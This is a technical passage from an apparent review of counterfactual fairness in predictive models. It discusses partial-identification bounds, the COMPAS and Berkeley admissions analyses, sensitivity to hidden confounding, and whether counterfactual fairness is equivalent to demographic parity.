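The simple formula cannot rule out zero for any record, so it leaves open whether the firm is fair. The response types rule out zero for clerical women and technical men, so the firm is unfair.

Wu and colleagues' own experiment shows the same pattern. They generated data from a known model without hidden confounding and treated effects between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair. The 2019 bound gave an interval 0.417 wide for each of four records, which was not enough to classify any of them as fair or unfair. The linear programme classified two. It narrowed one record's interval from [−0.438, −0.021] to [−0.078, −0.021], which is fair, and the other's from [−0.119, 0.298] to [0.128, 0.285], which is unfair.

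On the Adult income data, the linear programme classified four of eight groups as unfair and one as fair at the same tolerance, and left three undecided. The older bound classified four of the eight. All these results depend on the assumed graph, and Fawkes and colleagues' test suggests that the usual kind of model gives wrong counterfactuals for sex in this data set.

Hidden confounding can make the method useless. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues added a hidden cause with 100 possible values and measured the effect along some of the paths from A to the decision. The four resulting intervals were each exactly 1 wide, for example from −0.455 to 0.545, so the data left the counterfactual probability anywhere between 0 and 1. Intervals that wide had to contain the true effect, yet Wu and colleagues treat the fact that they did as validation.

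Wu and colleagues suggest using response types only for the variables that prevent identification, because the number of response types grows so quickly with the number of causes.

The predictor partly determines whether an interval is narrow enough. If the technical division made offers to 14% of its applicants instead of 80%, nobody's chance of an offer could change by more than 4 percentage points under any Markovian model with this graph. A designer can therefore guarantee approximate fairness by limiting how strongly the predictor responds to mediators, without knowing how A affects them. Proving the effect to be exactly zero is much harder, since both ends of the interval would have to be zero.

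### Intervals for the COMPAS scores

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* draws a large sample of models that fit the data instead of solving for the extremes. A causal discovery algorithm first infers a set of possible graphs from patterns of independence, and the analyst discards those that conflict with background knowledge. For each remaining graph, the program repeatedly draws a distribution for the latent variables and a set of equations compatible with the data, then calculates the effect. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

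The latent variables can be of any kind, but the program represents each one with a finite number of values. The paper proves that this can be done without loss of generality when the observed variables are discrete. With four binary variables that share hidden causes, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough.

These intervals need more careful reading than the bounds from a linear programme. When two models fit the data equally well, their relative weight comes from the prior, the distribution assumed before the data are used. A counterfactual value can therefore fall outside the 95% interval because the prior makes it rare, even though it is fully compatible with the records. The paper suggests using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

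The main application is to the COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, where a score above 5 out of 10 counts as high. For race, the effect required by counterfactual fairness was exactly zero. This followed from the graph, which contained no directed path from race to the score, and not from an estimate. The entire observed gap of 25.4 points between African-American and other defendants was therefore classed as a spurious effect, with an interval from 23.5 to 27.7 points.

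The narrowest result in the study therefore depends most on the graph. Plečko and Bareinboim treat earlier offences as a mediator between race and the score (see the first section). An analyst who accepts their graph cannot conclude that the scores are counterfactually fair. The 2025 paper argues that even the spurious effect should count as unfair, because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against African-American defendants.

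The effect of sex depended on the defendant's earlier offences and current charge. A woman with at most two earlier offences and a misdemeanour charge would have been between 7.9 and 47.4 percentage points more likely to get a high score had she been a man. A woman with more than two earlier offences and a felony charge would have been between 2.0 and 40.8 points less likely to get one. The intervals for the other two combinations included zero. The interval for the average indirect effect, −5.8 to 17.4 points, also included zero, as one would expect if opposite effects partly offset each other.

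The results for age are less clear. The paper concludes that being over 30 has a negative direct effect on the chance of a high score, but the interval for that comparison runs from −23.5 to +0.1 points, which just includes zero. For people under 30 with more than two earlier offences, the counterfactual effect of being over 30 was positive, at 2.9 to 36.7 points for those with a misdemeanour charge and 1.2 to 25.4 points for those with a felony charge. The sampling did not converge for people with fewer offences.

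### Hidden causes of limited strength

Bounds that allow any amount of hidden confounding are often too wide to be useful, but assuming there is none is often unrealistic. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes a maximum strength for the confounding and calculates how unfair the predictor could be within that limit. The analyst can repeat this with stronger confounding until the conclusion about the predictor's fairness changes.

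For example, suppose A affects a student's grades X, with X = 2A + U_X, and grades affect a test score T, with T = X + U_T. Half the students have A = 1, and the latent variables U_X and U_T each have a variance of 1. A school fits a regression of T on X and ranks students by the residual, the part of T that grades do not explain. If the latent variables are independent, the residual is U_T and the ranking is counterfactually fair.

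Now suppose private tutoring, which nobody recorded, raises both grades and test scores, so that the latent variables have a correlation of ρ. The regression slope rises from 1 to 1 + ρ/2, and the residual becomes

U_T − (ρ/2)X = U_T − (ρ/2)U_X − ρA.

Changing A now shifts every student's score by ρ. A school that tolerates a shift of 0.1 can accept a correlation of up to 0.1. It may not know the true correlation, but it can ask people who know the schools whether 0.1 is a plausible limit. In this example, including A in the regression would also remove the problem.

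Niki Kilbertus, Philip Ball and three co-authors applied this approach to counterfactual fairness in 2019. They kept the causal graph fixed, varied the covariance between latent variables, and bounded the resulting unfairness. In *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (2023), Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel point out that this work is limited because it assumes additive noise and allows features to share hidden causes with each other but not with A.

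Schröder and colleagues remove both limits, but they bound direct, indirect and spurious effects instead of counterfactual fairness. A parameter Γ controls the strength of the hidden cause, and Γ = 1 means no confounding. If the two groups are equally large and Γ is 2, each value of the hidden cause can be at most a third more or less common in a group than in the whole population. The method splits each effect into parts that each involve only one intervention, bounds each part, and combines the bounds. It then trains a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst-case effects below a chosen limit.

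On synthetic data with a hidden cause, an ordinary network had an indirect effect between −25 and −14 points. Training a network for fairness while assuming no confounding reduced this to between −4 and −2, and the new method reduced it to between −2 and −1. Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a survey of American prisoners. The ordinary network gave non-white offenders much longer sentences than white offenders, while the new method gave both groups sentences of similar length. Nobody knows the true effects in the prison data, so this result cannot confirm that the method removed the right amount of the difference.

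The guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough, and we cannot tell from the data how large it must be. The guarantee also does not extend to counterfactual fairness, because the three effects are averages over a group.

### Several models at once

Experts may disagree about which of a few specific causal models is correct. Chris Russell, Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and Ricardo Silva proposed in 2017 to train one predictor that is approximately fair under all of them. The analyst specifies the models, and training penalises the predictor when its predictions for a person differ too much between the actual and imagined worlds in any model.

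The additive and mirror equations from the law school discussion show how much this limits a predictor. Under the additive equation, X = 2A + U, the predictor c(X − 2A) is fair for any weight c, because it equals cU. Under the mirror equation, a person with A = 1 and X = 3 would have had X = −1 in the other group, so their prediction would fall from c to −c, a change of 2c. If the prediction may change by at most 0.1 for everybody within one unit of their group's average, c can be at most 0.05, and the predictor can make only small distinctions between people. A linear predictor that is exactly fair under both equations would have to give everybody the same score.

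This approach protects people from unfairness only under the models on the experts' list. Bounds cover every model that fits the graph and the data, so they are often inconclusive. The choice between the two depends on whether the list is likely to include a model close to the true one.

Robertson and colleagues' FairPFN in effect replaces the short list with the synthetic models used in its training, and reversals like the mirror equation are probably rare among them. Because it gives one prediction instead of an interval, a user cannot tell whether the models that fit the data lead to similar or very different predictions.

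How much approximation to allow also matters for systems that learn while making decisions. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (Huang, Zhang and Wu, 2021) studies software that recommends items to a stream of customers and learns from their responses. In each round, the software chooses only among items for which changing the customer's protected attribute would change their expected benefit by no more than a tolerance τ. It starts from a policy known to be safe, whose greatest unfairness is Δ. The guaranteed limit on the benefit lost while learning is proportional to 1/(τ − Δ), so if Δ is 0.1, reducing τ from 0.3 to 0.15 makes that limit four times as large. Huang and colleagues assume a Markovian model.

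### Arrows of unknown direction

All these methods need at least a graph, and data often determine only part of one. Suppose the records contain an applicant's ethnic group, the region where the applicant's parents lived and the office that handles the application. Ethnic group and office are correlated overall but independent among people from the same region. If there are no hidden causes, three graphs fit this pattern:

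- ethnic group → region → office
- office → region → ethnic group
- ethnic group ← region → office

If the analyst knows that the region affects the likely ethnic group, only the second and third graphs remain. The direction of the arrow between region and office is still unknown, but neither variable is a descendant of ethnic group in either graph. A predictor that uses only these two variables is therefore counterfactually fair by Kusner and colleagues' lemma.

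Knowing one arrow can also rule out every feature. If the three variables are sex, choice of course and hobby, and they have the same pattern of independence, an analyst may assume that nothing in the data causes sex. That leaves only the first graph, in which both the course and the hobby are descendants of sex.

Aoqi Zuo and co-authors turned this reasoning into an algorithm in 2022. It sorts features into definite descendants of A, definite non-descendants, and possible descendants, which descend from A in some of the graphs that fit but not in others. Using only the definite non-descendants guarantees counterfactual fairness. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, proves that there are no possible descendants exactly when the direction of every arrow touching A is known.

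The guarantee is more useful in some data sets than in others. In records of 395 students taking mathematics, the 2024 paper identified only four features as descendants of sex: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. In a data set of 32,581 borrowers, every feature was a descendant of age, so the approach left no features to use for prediction.

The 2024 method therefore allows descendants of A as inputs and penalises the predictor for the total effect of A on its predictions. This can work without a complete graph. For example, sex may influence both course and hobby, with only the direction of the arrow between those two unknown. Setting everybody's sex to a then gives the joint distribution of courses and hobbies found in group a, and the designer can average the predictor over that distribution whichever way the arrow points. More generally, the total effect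 on such a predictor is identifiable when no arrow of unknown direction touches A.

The same condition applies to no proxy discrimination, with the proxy P in place of A, but it may be harder to satisfy in practice. An analyst can often assume that nothing else in the data causes a person's sex, so every arrow at A points away from it. A proxy such as home language does have causes, so the analyst has to determine the direction of each of its arrows separately.

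Counterfactual fairness does not fit this scheme, because even a complete graph is usually not enough to calculate the counterfactuals when the record contains a mediator. The 2024 paper describes calculating them on partly directed graphs as an open challenge.

If the direction of an arrow at A remains uncertain, the paper's method lists the possible directions and penalises the average unfairness across the resulting graphs. This average can look acceptable even when the predictor is very unfair under one of the graphs, so a designer who wanted a guarantee would use the worst case instead. The method also assumes no hidden common causes and no selection into the data.

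### Auditing with many graphs

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to auditing an existing classifier. The method resamples the training data many times and runs a causal discovery algorithm on each sample. It then lists all the graphs consistent with the algorithm's output and fits a set of equations to each one. Each fitted model produces a counterfactual version of every person in the test data. The audit reports how often the classifier's decision differs between a person and their counterfactual version, with an interval showing how much this rate varies between graphs.

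In a synthetic test with a protected attribute A and two features, Valério and colleagues audited a classifier and estimated that 20.5% of its negative decisions would become positive if A changed from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 60%. When they assumed that neither feature could cause A, the estimate rose to 57.9%, with an interval from 50% to 66.7%. When they instead only ruled out an arrow from A to the first feature, it fell to 0.4%, with an interval from 0 to 6.7%. The same data led to a fairly confident finding of unfairness under the first assumption and a confident finding of fairness under the second. A narrow interval means that the permitted graphs give similar results, possibly because the analyst has excluded the correct graph.

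They also trained three classifiers to predict reoffending from the Broward County records, without race as an input. If race, age and sex come before all the other variables, between 27% and 42% of the white defendants whom a classifier predicted would not reoffend would have received the opposite prediction had they been African-American. For one classifier, the lower and upper bounds were both 28.8%.

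This seems to contradict the study of COMPAS scores, which found exactly zero for race. The two studies examine different predictors and treat race differently. Valério and colleagues place race before criminal history and assume no hidden common causes, so they count a correlation between the two as an influence of race. The COMPAS study allows hidden common causes and attributes the correlation to them.

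Some uncertainty remains despite the width of zero. Valério and colleagues isolate the uncertainty about the graph by fitting linear equations and calculating a single counterfactual for each person. This leaves out the uncertainty about the equations, which Wu and colleagues' bounds measure for a fixed graph. The sampling method in the COMPAS study can handle both kinds of uncertainty together, although that study used only one graph for each protected attribute.

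### One test for several notions at Berkeley

An analyst may also ask whether the data are compatible with any fair model at all. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, ask this about several definitions of fairness, all of which treat the choice of department as legitimate:

- Graphical: the causal graph has no arrow from sex to admission.
- Counterfactual: with the department fixed, no applicant's decision would change if their sex were different.
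- Interventional: with everyone assigned to the same department, the admission rate would not depend on sex.

The interventional definition is weaker than the other two, because opposite effects on different applicants can cancel out. But Bhadane and colleagues prove that any data set compatible with one of the three definitions is compatible with all of them. So no statistical test on the records can distinguish between the definitions, even though they belong to different levels of the ladder of causation.

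If there are no hidden common causes, the shared test is whether admission is independent of sex within each department. A process that fails this test is unfair under every definition, but one that passes may still be unfair under the graphical or counterfactual definition, since a department could work like the firm with the two one-sided interviewers. Bhadane and colleagues call a case that passes "undecidable".

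The test changes if something unrecorded affects both the choice of department and admission. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to the original Berkeley analysis, with the applicant's state of residence as an example. Technical skill is another possible hidden cause. Comparing men and women within a department can then mislead, because the men and women who apply there may differ in that hidden respect. The shared test becomes an inequality that must hold for every department d:

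max P(d, admitted | a) + max P(d, rejected | a) ≤ 1,

where each maximum is over the two sexes.

The inequality follows because, if sex has no direct influence, department d would either admit or reject each person whatever their sex. The share of men who apply to d and are admitted therefore cannot exceed the share of all people whom d would admit, and the share of women who apply to d and are rejected cannot exceed the share of all people whom d would reject. Since the shares whom d would admit and reject add up to one, the shares of men admitted and women rejected can add up to at most one.

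Suppose 80% of each sex apply to one department, which admits 90% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. The sum is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.36, which exceeds 1, so the department must be discriminating. If only 15% of each sex apply there, the same admission rates give a sum of 0.255, and the test does not detect discrimination. The bounds on the direct effect of being a woman then run from −95.5 to +74.5 percentage points.

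Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to the six largest Berkeley departments. They drew a million possible sets of true rates based on the data, and none violated the inequality. They conclude that fairness is undecidable from these records. But each department received less than a third of the applications from each sex, so the sum could not have exceeded two thirds. The records would have passed the test even if every department had admitted all its male applicants and rejected all its female applicants.

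The path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness, which holds the department fixed, has the same test as the three definitions, both with and without the hidden cause. The natural direct effect has a weaker test because it averages over departments. The basic 2017 definition needs a different test because it also counts the influence of sex on which department people apply to.

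## When counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity

Comparing admission rates for men and women is a simple test of whether Berkeley's admissions meet the basic 2017 definition. Bhadane and colleagues prove that if sex shares no causes with anything else in the model, a counterfactually fair admissions process must satisfy demographic parity. This result holds even if a hidden cause affects both department choice and admission, and it requires no structural equations. If the reverse were also true, so that equal prediction rates guaranteed counterfactual fairness, an analyst could apply the criterion without a causal model.

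### The lemma in the original supplement

In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor built on latent variables satisfies demographic parity if A and X fully determine the latent variables it uses, and any recorded features it uses are independent of A given those latent variables. The lemma also requires the latent variables to be independent of A, which the supplement assumes.

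The red car predictor meets these conditions. The insurer can calculate aggressiveness as U = X − 2A, and U has the same distribution in both racial groups, so the prediction 3U does too. Kusner and colleagues point out that data can falsify this implication. If X − 2A were higher on average in one group, the insurer's model would be wrong.

Demographic parity can fail when the record leaves U uncertain. One example is the hiring-model score that equals the average of U_X given the record. Half of the women score 0.25 and half score 0.75, while 70% of the men score 0.35 and 30% score 0.85. Both groups average 0.5, but their distributions differ.

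### Two theorems, one in each direction

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are essentially equivalent. They assume that the latent variables are independent of the protected attribute A, because by definition no observed variable causes a latent one, and no causal model they knew of had an arrow into A. They also defend the assumption on moral grounds, since they take latent variables to represent what is within a person's control and think a person's merit should not depend on race.

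Their proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity starts with the averaging step that showed a counterfactually fair predictor has zero ETT:

P(y_a | a) = P(y_a' | a).

If the latent variables are independent of A and the members of group a had instead belonged to group a', their predictions would have had the same distribution as those of the actual members of a'. The right-hand side therefore equals P(y | a'), and the left-hand side is P(y | a), so parity holds. This argument doesn't require the record to determine the latent variables, but the lemma does, because a predictor that averages over an uncertain U may not be counterfactually fair.

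The theorem in the other direction starts with any predictor that satisfies parity and "trivially" modifies it:

1. Declare each person's prediction to be their latent variable, u.
2. Define a new predictor that simply outputs u.
3. Observe that u is independent of A, because the original predictor satisfied parity.
4. Conclude that the new predictor is counterfactually fair, since changing A leaves u as it was.

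For the firm that hires everyone who took physics, this makes "got an offer" a latent trait that each applicant would have kept as the other sex. Applicants would indeed keep it in the model where the school alone determines the subject. In the model where schools steer girls and boys in opposite directions, every decision would flip, even if the decision is called a latent trait.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor satisfying demographic parity can be unfair under a causal model specified in advance. They explain that their result applies when they can build "a causal model of our choice". But in practice we want to know whether a predictor is fair in the world that produced the data.

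### Silva's reply

Silva uses three graphs to show when counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. A influences X in all of them. In the first, the predictor uses only U, the latent cause of X, and U is unrelated to A, so parity follows. Parity is not guaranteed in the other two. The second graph allows an association between A and U, and in the third, the predictor uses features that come before A and may be associated with it.

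For example, the firm with a northern and a southern office is counterfactually fair but has unequal offer rates. Selection can also link A with U, as it did at the college where less able men applied but less able women did not.

Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem in this direction is therefore correct under their assumption, but the definition of counterfactual fairness doesn't include that assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover path-dependent counterfactual fairness. If choice of department is an acceptable path, a university can satisfy that version while admitting men and women at different rates.

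Silva rejects the other theorem altogether. He says it confuses a mathematical construct with a latent variable that has a causal meaning, and he gives a counterexample in which nothing confounds A. Suppose X is normally distributed in each group, with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. A designer standardises it within each group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A.

The scores now have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Let ρ be the correlation between the values of X that a person would have in the two groups. If someone scores 2, their score in the other group would be drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². Counterfactual fairness requires that score to be exactly 2, which happens only if ρ = 1. We cannot determine ρ from records or from experiments on A.

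An equation such as X = 2A + U uses the same U in both worlds, which fixes ρ at 1. Demographic parity then implies counterfactual fairness for linear predictors, but only because the equation supplies the missing value of ρ.

A weaker version of the rejected theorem does hold, since any predictor that satisfies demographic parity is counterfactually fair in at least one causal model that fits the data. One such model first draws a prediction from the distribution that both groups share, then draws the person's features from those found in their group with that prediction. Changing the group in this model changes the features but never the prediction. This does not establish equivalence, because the predictor is fair in only one of the continuum of models that Fawkes and Evans describe.

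### The law school data again

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six predictors on the law school data. Two of them adjust an ordinary prediction to produce parity. One rescales it using the mean and spread of the person's group, as in Silva's counterexample. The other finds the person's percentile within their group and assigns the value at that percentile in the whole population.

The last column below gives the p-value from a test of whether predictions are typically higher in some groups than in others, using four groups defined by race and sex. A small p-value is evidence against parity.

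| Predictor | Error (RMSE) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Without race and sex | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Latent knowledge | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Additive errors | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Rescaled within groups | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Matched by percentile | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the two simple methods outperform all three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. If fairness is measured by parity, the table supports this for the comparison with latent knowledge. But the additive-error predictor is more accurate than either simple method. The predictor without race and sex should not be in the comparison, because it uses grades and test scores, which Kusner and colleagues considered descendants of race and sex. Silva finds it puzzling that the paper presents this predictor as the original level 1. The experiment does not show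 whether the simple methods are counterfactually fair, since that depends on how a student's scores in the two worlds are related.

In a random sample of 40 Black men, the simple methods ranked individuals in the same order as the ordinary predictor, while the other methods changed the order greatly. Rosenblatt and Witter think a fair algorithm should preserve the order within each group, because that makes the algorithm more transparent. Silva replies that predictors using different information will naturally disagree when the data predict grades so poorly. He applied the percentile method both to students' true grades and to a regression's predictions of them, and the two rankings were only weakly related. Preserving the regression's order therefore does little to preserve the order of the students' true grades.

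### Which group criterion matches depends on the data

Counterfactual fairness can also coincide with two other group criteria, equalised odds and calibration. Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that the match depends on how the data were generated. Equalised odds requires that, among people with the same outcome, each group is equally likely to get a positive prediction. Calibration requires that, among people with the same prediction, the outcome is equally common in each group.

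| Why A and the outcome are associated | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in recording the outcome | Race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not who commits one | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | Disease and social position both affect who has laboratory tests | Equalised odds |
| Selection on the features | Financial records and group both affect who becomes a bank's customer | Calibration |

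In each case, a counterfactually fair predictor uses only the part of the record that A does not influence. For recidivism, that part is unrelated to race, so predictions have the same distribution in every group.

Selection into the data changes this. Suppose 10% of both richer and poorer patients have a disease. Every sick patient has a laboratory test, as do half of the healthy richer patients and a tenth of the healthy poorer ones. Among those tested, 18% of the richer patients and 53% of the poorer ones are sick. A predictor that flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, whatever their social position, satisfies equalised odds. But it flags 23% of the richer patients tested and 47% of the poorer ones, so enforcing demographic parity would make it treat richer and poorer patients with the same disease status differently.

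At the bank, financial records may predict repayment equally well in both groups, even if one group has stronger finances on average. Group membership then adds nothing to a prediction that uses all the relevant information in the records, so the prediction is calibrated. Counterfactual fairness and calibration match only if the predictor uses all of that information. Giving every customer the same prediction would be counterfactually fair, but it wouldn't be calibrated if repayment rates differed between the groups.

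Anthis and Veitch make three assumptions:

- Nothing confounds A.
- Once A is known, only the features that A does not influence carry information about the outcome.
- The data satisfy faithfulness.

One experiment used the Adult income data with a simulated protected attribute, A. Its counterfactually fair predictor averaged the predictions an ordinary model made for each value of A. In each of the three settings, the gap on the matching criterion was at most 0.004, while the gaps on the other criteria ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. These results confirm that the fair predictor satisfied the matching criterion, but they don't test whether satisfying the criterion makes a predictor fair.

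That reverse step depends on faithfulness. Anthis and Veitch suggest enforcing counterfactual fairness with existing tools for group fairness, but faithfulness is hard to defend in that use. A designer who adjusts a predictor until it satisfies parity may do so by making the effects of A cancel, which faithfulness rules out. Silva makes a similar point about linear predictors that combine A and X to achieve parity. Faithfulness is more plausible when an auditor examines a predictor that nobody has adjusted to satisfy parity.

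### Parity at each level of ability

Generali Lince and colleagues replace overall parity with parity among people who have the same value of a latent variable, V. In their example, V is a student's ability, which is independent of gender. They prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if, at every level of ability, its predictions have the same distribution for each gender. Because ability is independent of gender, parity at every level implies overall parity, but the converse does not hold.

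Two features of the method make this reduction possible. A known function gives the exact value of V, so the method doesn't need the abduction step. Fresh noise redraws every other influence on the student's features, so the actual and counterfactual worlds share only V. The distribution of predictions a girl would have received as a boy is therefore the distribution among boys of her ability, which an analyst can estimate from records.

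In the school example, whether the firm passes can depend on these assumptions. If the kind of school is V, the analyst needs a function that recovers it from a pupil's subject and sex. In one model, all pupils who take physics attend the first kind of school, while in the other, girls who take physics attend the first kind and boys the second, so knowing the function means knowing which model is true. If the school is instead part of the fresh noise, the firm passes under both models, because a redrawn pupil of either sex takes physics half the time.

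Drawing fresh noise also changes the definition. In the 2017 version, one side of the equation is the prediction that people with a given record actually get. Here the features are redrawn on both sides, even when gender stays the same, so the comparison is the same for students with equal ability but different coursework. Generali Lince and colleagues choose this to average out accidental disturbances. Their version suits someone who considers those disturbances irrelevant to fairness, but it cannot detect a disturbance that helps boys and harms girls by the same amount.

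The paper's method divides V into intervals and aligns the groups' predictions within each one. With narrower intervals, it compares more similar people but has fewer records in each interval. Besides the cube-root guarantee on unfairness noted earlier, the paper proves that no method can estimate the most accurate fair predictor at a faster rate in the worst case.

In a synthetic test, X rose with V in one group and fell with V in the other, much like the mirror equation. A method that enforced only overall parity removed the gap between groups but left a quarter of the original model's counterfactual unfairness. The new method removed both, but its error was 18% higher than the parity method's.

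On the law school data, the results depended on the method used to estimate V. The table compares Black and white students and shows each quantity as a multiple of its value for the original predictor.

| Source of V | Method | Error | Counterfactual unfairness | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 causal model | Overall parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| The 2017 causal model | Parity at each V | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
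| Variational autoencoder | Overall parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Variational autoencoder | Parity at each V | 1.002 | 0.2 | 0.769 |

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns latent variables from data. When it was used to learn V, enforcing overall parity increased the measured counterfactual unfairness more than sixteenfold, while the new method left most of the parity gap. If V were independent of race and the new method had fully equalised predictions at every level of V, the overall gap would also have disappeared. The remaining gap suggests that the learned V still contains information about race, a risk that Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge.

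### What a statistical test can show

If nothing confounds the protected attribute A, a predictor whose predictions are distributed differently across the groups defined by A is not counterfactually fair. When the analyst is unsure about confounding, such a difference shows only that the predictor is counterfactually unfair or the no-confounding assumption is wrong.

The additive-error predictor for the law school is fair by construction if its model is right, so a failed test counts against the model. Rosenblatt and Witter found that the residuals for pre-law grades and the entrance exam differed between groups, with p-values of 0.013 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This contradicts the assumption that the residuals are independent of race and sex, at least for the version they fitted.

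The latent knowledge variable K passed the same test, with a p-value of 0.951. A p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, though Rosenblatt and Witter read this one as making independence very likely. The test can also miss a difference in spread between groups with the same median, and it cannot detect the reversal of K's sign in one group, discussed earlier.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for predictors that should ignore irrelevant changes to their input. Such a predictor satisfies an independence condition, but the condition is "necessary but not sufficient" because it concerns distributions, while the goal concerns individual cases. The paper reports that enforcing independence still worked well in its experiments. That is a reason to try the method where experience suggests it helps, but an auditor can't tell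 from those results whether a particular predictor ignores irrelevant changes.

Prediction rates can still limit how many decisions would change with A. Suppose nothing confounds A and a firm makes offers to 10% of each group. The formula in Fawkes and Evans then implies that at least 80% of applicants would have received the same decision in either group, whatever the causal model. But the other 20% could include every applicant who got an offer.
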